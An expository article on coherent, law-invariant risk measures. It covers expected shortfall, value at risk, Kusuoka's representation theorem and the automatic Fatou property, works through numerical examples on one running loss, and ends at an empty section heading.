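# Law-invariant coherent risk measures, the expected value and optimal risk sharing

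## Risk measures and the properties asked of them

A risk measure is a function that turns an uncertain loss into a single number. A bank supervisor can read the number as the capital that a bank must hold against a position, and a decision maker can read it as the certain loss that would be just as bad as the uncertain one. In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath (1999) proposed four properties for risk measures and called those that have all four "coherent". In *On Law Invariant Coherent Risk Measures*, Kusuoka (2001) studied the coherent risk measures that are also law-invariant, meaning that they depend on a loss only through its probability distribution.

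Each requirement is easy to defend on its own, but together they are surprisingly restrictive. A coherent, law-invariant risk measure never assigns a loss a value below its expectation, and if it assigns exactly the expectation to one uncertain loss, it does so for every loss. Both facts depend on the exact definitions, and they matter when several agents who measure risk this way divide a common loss.

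### Losses, distributions and quantiles

Let Ω be the set of possible states of the world, exactly one of which will occur. A loss X assigns an amount X(ω) to each state ω, with gains counted as negative. Much of the literature, including Kusuoka and Artzner and colleagues, counts gains as positive, so the original formulas have minus signs that do not appear below. A constant loss has the same amount in every state. Each loss is bounded, meaning that its amounts never exceed some fixed size, except in one example that drops this restriction.

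A reference probability P, which may come from statistics or expert opinion, gives each event (each set of states) a probability. The distribution of X under P describes the values X can take and how likely they are, and the probabilities P(X ≤ x) for all levels x determine it. The distribution leaves out which states produce the loss. For example, losing 100 if a fair coin lands heads has the same distribution as losing 100 if it lands tails, although the two losses never happen together.

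One loss, L, will serve as the running example. It is 0 with probability 0.80, 50 with probability 0.15 and 200 with probability 0.05. Its expected value, the average weighted by probability, is

E[L] = 0.80 · 0 + 0.15 · 50 + 0.05 · 200 = 17.5.

The quantile function q_X maps a probability s to the smallest amount x for which P(X ≤ x) is at least s. For L, it is 0 for s up to 0.80, 50 for s above 0.80 and up to 0.95, and 200 for s above 0.95. Value at risk at level p, written VaR_p(X), is q_X(p), so VaR_0.9(L) = 50. A firm that holds 50 against L can pay in at least 90 percent of cases. VaR_0.9(L) would still be 50 if the largest loss were 200 million instead of 200.

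Expected shortfall takes the size of those large losses into account. It is the average of the quantiles above level p:

ES_p(X) = (1/(1 − p)) ∫ q_X(s) ds, with s running from p to 1.

The worst 20 percent of outcomes of L consist of the 15 percent in which L is 50 and the 5 percent in which it is 200, so ES_0.8(L) = (0.15 · 50 + 0.05 · 200)/0.20 = 87.5. In the worst 10 percent, the two amounts have equal weight, so ES_0.9(L) = (0.05 · 50 + 0.05 · 200)/0.10 = 125. At p = 0, expected shortfall is the expected value. ES_1 denotes the worst case, here 200. *Scenario-based Risk Evaluation* (2018) reports that the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, chose expected shortfall at level 0.975 for market risk.

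It is tempting to compute expected shortfall as the average loss given that the loss is at least VaR_p. For L at level 0.9 that gives 87.5 and not 125, because a loss of 50 or more has probability 0.20, twice the share wanted. Tasche (2002), in *Expected Shortfall and Beyond*, gives a definition that corrects for such jumps and points out that the uncorrected average lacks one of the four coherence properties, subadditivity. An equivalent formula, which Shen, Van Oosten and Wang (2024), in *Partial Law Invariance and Risk Measures*, take as their definition, avoids the trap:

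ES_p(X) = the minimum over all numbers x of x + E[max(X − x, 0)]/(1 − p).

For L and p = 0.9 the choice x = 50 gives 50 + (0.05 · 150)/0.10 = 125 again.

The probability space, meaning the states together with P, is atomless if every event B contains events of every probability between 0 and P(B). The space for a single throw of a die is not atomless, because the event "six" cannot be split further. Every atomless space has a random variable U that is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a standard fact that *Probability equivalent level of Value at Risk and higher-order Expected Shortfalls* (2022) also uses. Then q_X(U) has the same distribution as X, so every distribution occurs on the space, in many different arrangements over the states.

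Without this richness, law invariance can be an empty requirement. For example, on a space with only two states, of probability 0.4 and 0.6, two different losses never have the same distribution, so every function of losses is law-invariant. Kusuoka therefore assumes a space without atoms, as do most later authors.

### The axioms and the objections to them

**Monotonicity.** If X ≤ Y in every state, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y). A position that does at least as well whatever happens cannot need more capital. Castagnoli, Cattelan and colleagues (2021), in *Star-shaped Risk Measures*, count monotonicity among the broadly accepted properties, and a principled objection is hard to find. The practical objection is that it rules out the mean plus the standard deviation, which is familiar and easy to estimate.

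**Translation invariance.** For every constant c, ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c. This property comes from interpreting ρ(X) as capital. A firm that holds cash m against X faces X − m, and if the supervisor accepts positions of measured risk zero or less, the smallest sufficient m is ρ(X). Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, also work in the opposite direction. They start from a set of acceptable positions, where any position at least as good as an acceptable one is also acceptable, and define ρ(X) as the least cash that moves X into the set. Monotonicity and translation invariance then follow.

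El Karoui and Ravanelli (2007), in *Cash Sub-additive Risk Measures and Interest Rate Ambiguity*, object to cash additivity because the supervisor collects the reserve today while the loss falls later, so the two amounts are in different units. Suppose the interest rate over the period will turn out to be 0 or 10 percent. A certain loss of 110 at the end then requires either 110 or 100 today, and nobody knows which. El Karoui and Ravanelli weaken the axiom to the inequality ρ(X + c) ≤ ρ(X) + c for c ≥ 0. *Beyond cash-additive risk measures* (2012) replies that such a property needs a justification in terms of the positions the supervisor accepts or the asset in which the firm keeps its reserve. For instance, the inequality always holds if that asset is a bond that can default only on its interest payment. If the discount rate is known, it is enough to state all amounts in money of one date,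 as the theory of coherent risk measures normally assumes.

**Subadditivity.** For all losses X and Y, ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y). Combining two positions creates no additional risk. If the inequality failed, a firm could lower its capital requirement by splitting itself in two, an incentive that Tasche mentions. Within a firm, subadditivity also makes the sum of the desks' measured risks an upper bound on the measured risk of the whole firm.

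Critics of subadditivity start from the case Y = X, where the inequality becomes ρ(2X) ≤ 2ρ(X). Doubling a very large position may more than double its risk, because a holder who must sell it quickly drives down the price. Castagnoli and colleagues conclude that subadditivity tends to leave out the effects of concentration.

**Positive homogeneity** requires ρ(λX) = λρ(X) for every λ > 0. One reason to want it is that the choice between euros and cents should not matter. Artzner and colleagues gave a different argument, retold by Castagnoli and colleagues. Liquidity risk gives ρ(λX) ≥ λρ(X) for λ > 1, so the ratio ρ(λX)/λ never falls as the position grows. Subadditivity gives ρ(nX) ≤ nρ(X) for every whole number n, so the ratio at n is no higher than at 1. The ratio therefore equals ρ(X) at every whole number, and because it never falls, it must be constant, which gives positive homogeneity.

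The argument is valid, but someone who takes its first step out of concern for liquidity wanted a strict inequality and ends up with an equality. Föllmer and Weber add that under positive homogeneity an acceptable position remains acceptable at a million times the size, which they find financially questionable. A defender of the axiom can answer that the loss itself should include the liquidity cost. If selling twice as many shares costs more than twice as much, the loss on the doubled holding is larger than 2X, and the axiom places no limit on its risk. This answer works when the analyst can model the cost of selling, but it doesn't help a supervisor who sees only the loss at current prices.

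**Convexity** means that ρ(λX + (1 − λ)Y) ≤ λρ(X) + (1 − λ)ρ(Y) for λ between 0 and 1. Föllmer and Schied (2002), in *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints*, proposed it as a replacement for both subadditivity and positive homogeneity, and Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin did the same independently. Under convexity, diversification still does no harm, but risk can grow faster than the size of a position. A monotone, translation-invariant and convex function is called a convex risk measure. Coherent risk measures are the convex ones that are also positively homogeneous. Convexity and positive homogeneity give subadditivity, since ρ(X + Y) = 2ρ(X/2 + Y/2) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y). More generally, if ρ(0) = 0, any two of convexity, subadditivity and positive homogeneity imply the third.

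Castagnoli and colleagues object to convexity, which El Karoui and Ravanelli described in 2007 as largely accepted by academics and practitioners. One of their cases is a dealer who can choose between clearing houses, the firms that stand between buyers and sellers of derivatives and collect a margin from both. As a numerical illustration, suppose X loses 100 in state a and Y loses 100 in state b. One clearing house gives a the probability 0.1 and b the probability 0.3, the other has them reversed, and each charges the expected loss under its own probabilities. The dealer pays 10 for X at the first house, or 10 for Y at the second. For half of X plus half of Y, both houses charge 0.1 · 50 + 0.3 · 50 = 20. Diversification has doubled the charge, although each house uses a convex rule. If the dealer may send each half to the cheaper house, the total is 10 again. Convexity therefore fails because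 the dealer is restricted to one house, and such restrictions are fairly common in practice.

**Law invariance.** If X and Y have the same distribution under P, then ρ(X) = ρ(Y). Tasche roughly describes this property as "can be estimated from statistical observations only". A bank can estimate from past data how often losses of various sizes occur, and it needs nothing else to compute a law-invariant risk measure. Shen and colleagues call law invariance the fundamental property that makes risk measures applicable in practice. Actuaries customarily price insurance contracts by law-invariant rules (Bellini, Koch-Medina and colleagues, 2018, *Law-invariant insurance pricing and its limitations*), and *Rating criteria, risk measures, and risk consistency* (2025) finds some form of law invariance in the criteria for rating financial products. Decision theorists call it probabilistic sophistication.

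On an atomless space, law invariance and monotonicity together imply that ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y) if, at every level x, the loss Y is at least as likely as X to exceed x. This holds even if X is larger than Y in some states. If q_X and q_Y are the quantile functions and U is uniform on (0, 1), then q_X(U) and q_Y(U) have the same distributions as X and Y, and q_X(U) ≤ q_Y(U) in every state.

Critics worry about how heavily law invariance relies on the reference probability P. Shen and colleagues cite the mortgage-backed securities of 2008, for which models underestimated the distribution of losses and many companies held too little capital. They also describe a manager who has long records for a property insurance portfolio but only a short price history for a stock. If the two losses have the same distribution under the model, law invariance requires the manager to treat them as equally risky, although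 the first distribution is well established and the second is close to a guess. They propose requiring equal treatment only among losses that depend on the well-understood part of the model. *Scenario-based Risk Evaluation* instead uses several probabilities and requires equal treatment only for losses whose distributions agree under each of them. Coherence does not require a reference probability, so anyone who distrusts P can keep the four axioms and drop law invariance.

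### Seven functionals compared

Neither coherence nor law invariance implies the other. The table lists seven functionals, their values for L and their properties. The entropic measure is (1/γ) log E[exp(γX)], here with γ = 0.01. The last row uses a probability measure Q under which L is 200 with probability 0.10, 50 with probability 0.15 and 0 with probability 0.75.

| Functional | Value for L | Monotone | Translation invariant | Subadditive | Positively homogeneous | Convex | Law-invariant |
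|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value E[X] | 17.5 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Expected shortfall ES_0.9 | 125 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Worst case ES_1 | 200 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Value at risk VaR_0.9 | 50 | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Mean plus standard deviation | 62.98 | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Entropic measure, γ = 0.01 | 34.84 | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
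| Expected value under Q | 27.5 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

The first three rows are coherent and law-invariant, and Kusuoka showed that all such measures can be built from expected shortfalls. The only property that is not immediate is the subadditivity of expected shortfall, which follows quickly from the minimum formula. Let x and y attain the minimum in the formulas for ES_p(X) and ES_p(Y). In every state, max(X + Y − x − y, 0) is at most max(X − x, 0) + max(Y − y, 0). Putting x + y into the formula for X + Y therefore gives a value no larger than ES_p(X) + ES_p(Y), and the minimum, ES_p(X + Y), is at most that value. The argument does not require an atomless space. *An elementary proof of the dual representation of Expected Shortfall* (2023) also proves subadditivity on general spaces, by a different method.

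Value at risk is not subadditive. Take two independent losses, each equal to 100 with probability 0.04 and otherwise 0. Each is 0 with probability 0.96, so VaR_0.95 is 0 for either one, and a supervisor who relies on it requires no capital. The probability that neither loss occurs is 0.96 · 0.96 = 0.9216, which is below 0.95, so VaR_0.95 of the sum is 100. Either loss alone is rare enough to fall within the 5 percent of outcomes that value at risk leaves out, but the event that at least one occurs is not. Expected shortfall at the same level is 80 for each loss and 103.2 for the sum, which is less than the 160 obtained by adding the separate values.

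Tasche gives an example in which the distributions have no jumps. Two independent losses each exceed x with probability 1/(x + 2) for x above −1. VaR_0.99 is 98 for each loss and about 203.2 for their sum, so subadditivity fails, as it does at every other level. These losses have an infinite expected value, however, so they lie outside the bounded setting. Value at risk is convex for some families of losses. If all positions are jointly normally distributed, VaR_p is the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, and Föllmer and Weber note that it is then convex for levels p of one half or more.

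The mean plus the standard deviation is not monotone. A free lottery ticket that pays 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing shows this. Its loss X is −100 or 0, with mean −1 and standard deviation √99, about 9.95, so the sum is about 8.95. A supervisor using this rule would require capital of 8.95 from the ticket's owner and none from somebody with no position, although the ticket is never worse than nothing. This happens because the standard deviation counts surprising gains as well as surprising losses. Counting only deviations above the mean loss gives the measure E[X] plus the square root of E[max(X − E[X], 0)²], which is about −0.005 for the ticket. Tasche lists this semi-deviation measure among the coherent and law-invariant ones.

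The entropic measure is not positively homogeneous, because doubling L almost quadruples it, from 34.84 to 137.06. Since 2L is L + L, the same figures show that it is not subadditive either. Someone concerned about liquidity may welcome a measure that grows faster than L. The entropic measure is convex, and according to Föllmer and Weber it tends to the expected value as γ goes to 0 and to the worst case as γ grows without bound.

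The expected value under Q has all four coherence properties because it is an ordinary average, but it is not law-invariant. Suppose that within each of the events L = 0, L = 50 and L = 200, Q spreads its probability in the same proportions as P. Because the space is atomless, the event L = 0 contains an event B with P(B) = 0.05. Let L′ be 200 on B, 50 wherever L is 50, and 0 everywhere else. Then L and L′ have the same distribution under P. But Q(B) is 0.75 · 0.05/0.80, about 0.047, so the expected value under Q is about 16.9 for L′, against 27.5 for L. The value for L′ is also below the expected loss of 17.5 under P, which cannot happen with a law-invariant coherent risk measure.

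## What every coherent, law-invariant risk measure looks like

The expected value under a measure Q other than P is coherent but not law-invariant. Under a continuity condition, every coherent risk measure is the largest of a family of such expected values. If the risk measure is also law-invariant, it must be a weighted average of expected shortfalls or the largest of several such averages.

### Coherence alone

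A supervisor who does not want to rely on one probability measure can take a set 𝒬 of them, compute the expected loss under each, and keep the largest result:

ρ(X) = sup E_Q[X], with Q running over 𝒬.

The supremum, written sup, is the smallest number that none of the expected values exceeds, so it equals the largest expected value if there is one. Any such ρ is coherent. Monotonicity, translation invariance and positive homogeneity hold for each expected value separately and carry over to the supremum. Subadditivity holds because E_Q[X + Y] = E_Q[X] + E_Q[Y] ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y) for every Q, and taking the supremum over Q gives ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y). Decision theorists call this rule, with utilities in place of losses, maxmin expected utility.

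Kusuoka starts from a converse that Freddy Delbaen proved. Every coherent risk measure with the Fatou property is a supremum of expected losses over probability measures Q that give probability zero to every event that has probability zero under P. The Fatou property means that if losses X₁, X₂, … stay within a common bound and converge to X, then ρ(X) is at most the lower limit of ρ(Xₙ), so measured risk may drop in the limit but cannot jump up. The dual set is the largest set of measures that gives ρ as this supremum, and it consists of every such Q with E_Q[X] ≤ ρ(X) for all losses X.

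The proof separates a point from a convex set. A loss is acceptable if its measured risk is zero or less. By coherence, sums and positive multiples of acceptable losses are acceptable. If X is a loss and c is a number below ρ(X), then X − c is not acceptable, so some linear functional is positive at X − c and at most zero on all acceptable losses. Losses that are never positive are acceptable, so the functional is non-negative on non-negative losses, and after scaling it is an expected value E_Q. Since E_Q[X − c] > 0, we have E_Q[X] > c. This Q belongs to the dual set because Z − ρ(Z) is acceptable for every loss Z, which gives E_Q[Z] ≤ ρ(Z). Since c can be arbitrarily close to ρ(X), the supremum of E_Q[X] over the dual set is ρ(X).

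The Fatou property matters when the functional has to be an expected value under an ordinary probability measure. Without it, as Shen and colleagues note, the representation may need "probabilities" that add up correctly only over finitely many events. For an example of a coherent risk measure that lacks the property, let the states be the numbers from 0 to 1 with the uniform distribution, and let ρ(X) be the limit, as ε goes to 0, of the worst loss among states above 1 − ε. Let Xₙ be 1 on the states below 1 − 1/n and 0 on the rest. Then ρ(Xₙ) = 0 for every n, but the losses Xₙ increase to the constant 1, and ρ(1) = 1.

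A measure Q in the dual set has a density Y = dQ/dP, a non-negative random variable with E[Y] = 1. Q multiplies the probability of each state by Y, so E_Q[X] = E[XY]. For the measure Q in the table of seven functionals, Y is 2 where L is 200, 1 where L is 50 and 0.75/0.80 = 0.9375 where L is 0.

Let 𝒬 consist of P and this Q. The expected loss of L is larger under Q, so ρ(L) = 27.5. The expected loss of L′, the rearranged copy of L that puts the 200 on part of the event L = 0, is larger under P, so ρ(L′) = 17.5. Adding the averages of P and Q to 𝒬 would change neither number, since the expected loss under an average lies between those under P and Q.

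### Law invariance and rearranged densities

To treat L and L′ alike, the supervisor has to add a measure that doubles the probability of the states where L′ is 200. The same reasoning applies to every other arrangement of the loss. In general, if the dual set of a law-invariant coherent risk measure contains a density Y, it also contains every density Y′ with the same distribution as Y.

The proof rests on the Hardy–Littlewood rearrangement inequality. Take two equally likely states, losses a ≤ b and densities c ≤ d. Pairing large with large gives ac + bd, pairing large with small gives ad + bc, and the difference is (b − a)(d − c), which is never negative. With any finite number of equally likely states, one can keep swapping badly matched pairs until both lists are in the same order, and the sum never falls. Kusuoka proves the inequality for such step functions and passes to the limit,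 which gives

E[XY] ≤ ∫ q_X(s) q_Y(s) ds, with s running from 0 to 1.

On an atomless space, the bound is attainable. Ranking the states by their value of Y, with ties split evenly, gives a uniformly distributed U with Y = q_Y(U). The loss X̃ = q_X(U) has the same distribution as X and is large exactly where Y is large, so E[X̃Y] equals the integral.

Now let Y be in the dual set and let Y′ have the same distribution. For any loss X,

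E[XY′] ≤ ∫ q_X(s) q_Y(s) ds = E[X̃Y] ≤ ρ(X̃) = ρ(X).

The last inequality holds because Y is in the dual set, and the last equality is law invariance. So Y′ meets the condition for belonging to the dual set. Since every rearrangement of Y is available, the supremum of E[XY] over the dual set becomes

ρ(X) = sup ∫ q_X(s) q_Y(s) ds, with Y running over the densities in the dual set.

The formula depends on the two quantile functions and no longer involves the states. Both functions rise with s, so measured risk never falls below the expected loss. Conversely, any set of densities gives a coherent, law-invariant risk measure through this formula. For example, if the set consists of the density with values 2, 1 and 0.9375 and all its rearrangements, then L and L′ both have measured risk 50 · 0.15 · 1 + 200 · 0.05 · 2 = 27.5.

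Expected shortfall fits the same pattern. The dual set of ES_p consists of all densities that never exceed 1/(1 − p), and rearranging a density preserves this bound. Under this cap, the integral is largest when the density equals 1/(1 − p) on the worst 1 − p share of outcomes and 0 elsewhere, which gives the average of the quantiles above p.

### From densities to expected shortfalls

The quantile function φ = q_Y of a density Y is non-negative and non-decreasing, and it integrates to 1. Much of the literature calls φ a spectral function. If φ is a step function, the integral of φ·q_X is a weighted sum of expected shortfalls. A step of height h that begins at level p contributes h times the integral of q_X from p to 1, which is h(1 − p)·ES_p(X).

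The density with values 0.9375, 1 and 2 starts at 0.9375 at level 0, then rises by 0.0625 at level 0.80 and by 1 at level 0.95. The weights are therefore 0.9375 on ES_0, 0.2 · 0.0625 = 0.0125 on ES_0.8 and 0.05 · 1 = 0.05 on ES_0.95. They add up to 1 because their sum is the area under φ. For L this again gives 0.9375 · 17.5 + 0.0125 · 87.5 + 0.05 · 200 = 27.5.

A spectral function that rises smoothly has infinitely many tiny steps, and integration by parts replaces the sum with an integral. Let m be the resulting distribution of weight over the levels p. Pichler and Shapiro (2014), in *Uniqueness of Kusuoka Representations*, give formulas for both directions:

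φ(s) = ∫ 1/(1 − p) m(dp), over levels p from 0 to s, and
m([0, p]) = (1 − p)φ(p) + ∫ φ(s) ds, with s running from 0 to p.

Every spectral function thus corresponds to exactly one weighting. Substituting weightings for densities gives the theorem of Kusuoka. On an atomless space, ρ is a law-invariant coherent risk measure with the Fatou property exactly if there is a set ℳ of weightings with

ρ(X) = sup ∫ ES_p(X) m(dp), with m running over ℳ.

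The weightings may put weight on the level p = 1, the worst case, although no density corresponds to it. Since ES_p(X) rises to ES_1(X) as p approaches 1, one can approximate weight at 1 by weight at levels slightly below 1. Including the endpoint makes the largest possible ℳ compact, so for every loss some weighting attains the supremum.

The weighting that attains the maximum can change with the shape of the loss. The semi-deviation measure, which counts only deviations above the mean loss, is about 60.2 for L. Pichler and Shapiro derive its representation, and for L the best weighting puts 0.6722 on the expected value, 0.1522 on ES_0.8 and 0.1756 on ES_0.95.

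Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin (2005), in *Law invariant convex risk measures*, extended the theorem to convex risk measures. Their formula subtracts a penalty v(m) from each weighting m's average of expected shortfalls before taking the supremum. For the entropic measure, the penalty is easier to write in terms of a density Y, as E[Y log Y]/γ. With γ = 0.01, the best density for L is proportional to exp(0.01 · L). Under that density, the expected loss is 60.883 and the penalty is 26.045, and the difference is the 34.84 found earlier. Doubling L doubles every expected loss but not the penalties, so the entropic measure grows faster than the position.

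### One weighting and one distortion function

Two losses are comonotone if both are non-decreasing functions of the same random variable. They never hedge each other, so a supervisor might require ρ(X + Y) = ρ(X) + ρ(Y) for comonotone X and Y, which allows no reduction for holding them together. Kusuoka showed that this requirement reduces ℳ to a single weighting.

The quantile functions of comonotone losses add up, so each ES_p is additive for them, and so is any fixed average of expected shortfalls. Conversely, suppose ρ is additive for comonotone losses, and let m be a weighting that attains the supremum for the sum of comonotone losses X₁, …, Xₙ. The average of expected shortfalls under m is at most ρ(Xᵢ) for each Xᵢ, and these averages add up to ρ(X₁) + … + ρ(Xₙ), so m attains the supremum for each Xᵢ. Inserting the same U into the quantile functions of any finite number of distributions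 gives comonotone losses with those distributions, so one weighting attains the supremum for all of them. By compactness, one weighting attains the supremum for every distribution.

The supremum of two weightings can fail the requirement. Let ρ be the larger of ES_0.8 and the equal mixture of expected value and worst case. An insurer selling cover in slices might split L into a lower layer, equal to 50 whenever L is at least 50, and an upper layer, equal to a further 150 whenever L is 200. The layers are comonotone. The lower layer has measured risk 50, from ES_0.8, and the upper layer has 78.75, from the mixture, for a total of 128.75. L itself has an expected shortfall of 87.5 and a mixture value of 0.5 · 17.5 + 0.5 · 200 = 108.75, so ρ(L) is 108.75. The total for the separate layers is higher because each layer is measured with whichever weighting gives it the larger value, while ρ(L)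 applies a single weighting to both.

Layers also lead to a second formula. Cut a non-negative loss X into very thin horizontal layers, so that the layer at height x pays out whenever X exceeds x. All layers are comonotone. Under law invariance, the measured risk of losing 1 with probability t is a function of t alone. Call it g(t). Adding up the layers gives

ρ(X) = ∫ g(P(X > x)) dx, with x running from 0 to infinity.

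This is a distortion risk measure, and g is its distortion function. If a loss can be negative, one adds a constant to make it non-negative and subtracts the constant from the result. For ES_p the function is g(t) = min(t/(1 − p), 1), because a loss of 1 with probability t takes up a fraction t/(1 − p) of the worst 1 − p share of outcomes, and all of it once t reaches 1 − p. For a general weighting, g is the corresponding average of these concave functions, so it is also concave. The slope of g at t is φ(1 − t), so g is concave exactly when φ never decreases.

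Since P(L > x) is 0.20 for x below 50 and 0.05 for x between 50 and 200, a distortion risk measure gives L the value 50 · g(0.20) + 150 · g(0.05).

| Measure | Weighting | g(t) for t > 0 | g(0.20) | g(0.05) | Value for L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | all on ES_0 | t | 0.20 | 0.05 | 17.5 |
| Density 0.9375, 1, 2, rearranged | 0.9375 on ES_0, 0.0125 on ES_0.8, 0.05 on ES_0.95 | min(2t, t + 0.05, 0.9375t + 0.0625) | 0.25 | 0.10 | 27.5 |
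| Equal mixture of expected value and worst case | 0.5 on ES_0, 0.5 on ES_1 | 0.5 + 0.5t | 0.60 | 0.525 | 108.75 |
| Expected shortfall ES_0.9 | all on ES_0.9 | min(10t, 1) | 1 | 0.50 | 125 |
| Worst case | all on ES_1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 200 |

The mixture's distortion function jumps from 0 to 0.5 at t = 0, so even a very unlikely loss has at least half the measured risk of the same loss occurring with certainty. Value at risk also fits the integral formula. For VaR_0.9, the function g is 0 up to t = 0.1 and 1 above it, which gives 50 for L. This function is not concave, and value at risk is not coherent.

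### The smallest such measure above value at risk

A regulator that has used VaR_p may want a coherent, law-invariant replacement that never requires less capital. Kusuoka proved that if ρ is coherent, law-invariant and at least VaR_p for every loss, then it is at least ES_p for every loss. Expected shortfall at the same level is therefore the replacement that requires the least capital. For L and p = 0.9, any such replacement requires at least 125, while value at risk requires 50.

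To see why, consider a loss of 1 with probability 1 − p + ε, for a small ε > 0. Its VaR_p is 1, so ρ must assign it at least 1. A weighting m in ℳ that attains ρ for this loss assigns it the average of min((1 − p + ε)/(1 − s), 1) over the levels s. This average reaches 1 only if m puts all its weight on levels of at least p − ε. As ε goes to 0, the compactness of ℳ yields a weighting in ℳ with all its weight on levels of at least p. Expected shortfall rises with its level, so this weighting assigns every loss at least its ES_p.

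Without law invariance the result is false. Let C be the event that L is at most 50. For every event B with probability above 0.1, condition on both B and C occurring, and let ρ be the largest expected loss over all the resulting probability measures. B and C always overlap, because C has probability 0.95. This ρ is coherent, and ρ(L) is at most 50 because L never exceeds 50 on C. Yet ρ is never below VaR_0.9, because for any loss Z and any ε > 0, Z exceeds VaR_0.9(Z) − ε with probability above 0.1, so that event can serve as B. The same construction works for any other loss in place of L. There is therefore no smallest coherent measure above value at risk, since it would have to equal value at risk, which is not coherent.

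### Why law invariance makes the Fatou property automatic

Kusuoka's theorem assumed the Fatou property, but *Law Invariant Risk Measures have the Fatou Property* (Jouini, Schachermayer and Touzi, 2006) showed that the assumption is unnecessary. For bounded losses on an atomless space, every law-invariant convex risk measure has the property, and therefore so does every law-invariant coherent one. The measure that depended only on states close to 1 could fail it because it was not law-invariant.

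The proof divides the state space into N equally likely pieces, with X nearly constant on almost all of them, and averages the copies of X obtained by permuting the pieces in all N! ways. Every copy has the same distribution as X, and the average is close to the constant E[X]. Therefore, if a closed, convex set of losses contains, along with each loss, all losses with the same distribution, it contains E[X] whenever it contains X. Applying the same argument within each cell of a partition shows that the set also contains the conditional expectation of X, which replaces X on each cell with its average there.

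Jouini and colleagues apply this to the dual representation of ρ. Suppose the representation includes one of the "probabilities" that add up only over finitely many events. Averaging it over the cells of a finite partition gives an ordinary probability measure whose density is constant on each cell. By law invariance, this measure also belongs to the representation. As the partitions become finer, the ordinary measures approach the original functional, so they alone give the same supremum.

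A stronger condition, which Jouini and colleagues call the Lebesgue property, requires ρ(Xₙ) to converge to ρ(X) whenever the Xₙ stay within a common bound and converge to X. The worst-case measure violates it, because a loss of 1 with probability 1/n tends to 0 while its worst case remains 1. Jouini and colleagues showed that a law-invariant coherent measure has the Lebesgue property if and only if the weight on levels close to 1 becomes small uniformly over all weightings in ℳ.

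For unbounded losses the automatic result can fail. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Fatou Property of Law-invariant Risk Measures*, give a counterexample in which ρ(X) is the expected loss plus the distance from the positive part of X to the bounded losses. The distance depends on the norm. One choice of norm is the smallest λ for which E[exp(|X|/λ)] is at most 2. If X has an exponential distribution with mean 1, cutting it off at n leaves an excess of norm 1 + exp(−n), which falls to 1 as n grows, so the distance is 1 and ρ(X) = 2. Each cut-off loss min(X, n) is bounded, so its measured risk is just its expected loss, 1 − exp(−n). As n grows, the cut-off losses increase to X, but their measured risks tend to 1 instead of 2.

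The failure comes entirely from the extreme upper tail. Chen and colleagues show that on most classical spaces of losses, the Fatou property still holds automatically at every loss whose upper tail has vanishing norm. On spaces like the one in the example, *Fatou Property, representations, and extensions of law-invariant risk measures* (2017) proves Kusuoka's formula for measures that have the Fatou property, and shows that norm continuity, which is weaker, is not enough.

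### Measured risk and spread

Y exceeds X in convex order if the two have the same mean and E[u(X)] ≤ E[u(Y)] for every convex function u. *Law-Invariant Return and Star-Shaped Risk Measures* (2023) states the equivalent condition that the means are equal and ES_p(X) ≤ ES_p(Y) at every level p. Each weighted average of expected shortfalls is then at least as large for Y as for X, so Kusuoka's formula gives ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y) for every law-invariant coherent ρ.

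The averaging argument of Jouini and colleagues is another approach, which also covers convex risk measures. The losses with measured risk at most ρ(X) form a closed, convex set that contains all losses with the distribution of X, so the set contains the conditional expectations of X. Replacing a loss with its average on each cell of a partition therefore never raises its measured risk.

For example, suppose the owner of L exchanges it for a loss that is 0 when L is 0 and 87.5 otherwise, which is the average of L given that some loss occurs. The expected value is still 17.5. ES_0.9 falls from 125 to 87.5, and no law-invariant coherent measure rises. Value at risk, however, rises from VaR_0.9 = 50 to 87.5, because the possible loss of 200 did not affect it before and the exchange moves part of that loss to outcomes that do.

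Together with monotonicity, this extends to second-order stochastic dominance, which compares E[u(X)] and E[u(Y)] only for increasing convex u and does not require equal means. *Meyer risk measures* (2025) notes that much of the literature assumes law invariance and derives consistency with this order from it, using convexity and a mild continuity condition. Shen and colleagues state that a coherent ρ is law-invariant if and only if it respects second-order dominance. The "if" direction is easy, because two losses with the same distribution dominate each other. Someone who accepts coherence can therefore defend law invariance as aversion to spread under P, but this defence requires just as much trust in P.

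### When the representation is unique

If a measure has a single weighting, that weighting is unique. The measured risks of losing 1 with probability t determine g, the slope of g determines φ, and φ determines m. A set of several weightings is not unique, because one can add weightings that never give a larger risk than those already in the set. For example, adding ES_0.8 to a set that contains ES_0.9 does not change the measure, since ES_0.8 is never larger than ES_0.9.

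Pichler and Shapiro asked whether there is a smallest closed set of weightings that represents a given risk measure. They work with possibly unbounded losses that have a finite moment of some order p ≥ 1, and with risk measures that are finite for all such losses. Every law-invariant coherent risk measure in this setting has a closed representing set that is contained in all the others. This set can be found by taking the densities that are the only maximiser for at least one loss, converting their quantile functions into weightings, and adding the limits of those weightings.

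Redundant weightings can be hard to recognise. A weighting is redundant if another member of the set has a spectral function with at least as much area to the right of every level. This holds whenever moving weight to higher levels turns the first weighting into the other, but it can also hold when that is impossible. In one example of Pichler and Shapiro, 0.1 · ES_0.2 + 0.9 · ES_0.6 is never larger than 0.2 · ES_0.5 + 0.8 · ES_0.9, although the larger measure puts 0.2 of its weight on levels up to 0.5 and the smaller one only 0.1. For L, the values are about 41.6 and 107.

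Comparing weightings in pairs is enough to find the redundant ones in a set of two, but not in a set of three. Suppose a set consists of two weightings, neither of which always gives a value at least as large as the other's, and their average. Neither of the two alone makes the average redundant, but together they do, because the larger of their values is always at least the average.

All of this requires an atomless probability space. On a space with atoms, a coherent, law-invariant risk measure may have no such representation, though *Kusuoka Representations of Coherent Risk Measures in General Probability Spaces* (2013) shows that one exists if the measure extends coherently to all finite discrete distributions.

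### Relaxing law invariance

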